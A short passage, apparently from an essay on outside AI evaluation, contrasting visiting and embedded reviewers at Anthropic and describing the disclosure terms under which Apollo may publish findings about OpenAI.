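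Visiting reviewers can still learn important things. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said this review was separate from the embedded team and relied on internal data and staff interviews. He added that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. Nobody has published a comparison of what embedded and visiting evaluators find at the same company, though Anthropic now has both.

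Even an evaluator who has learned the context may not be able to publish all of it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Unwritten reasons are the hardest part of the context to publish under these terms because they are the hardest to learn without talking to employees.
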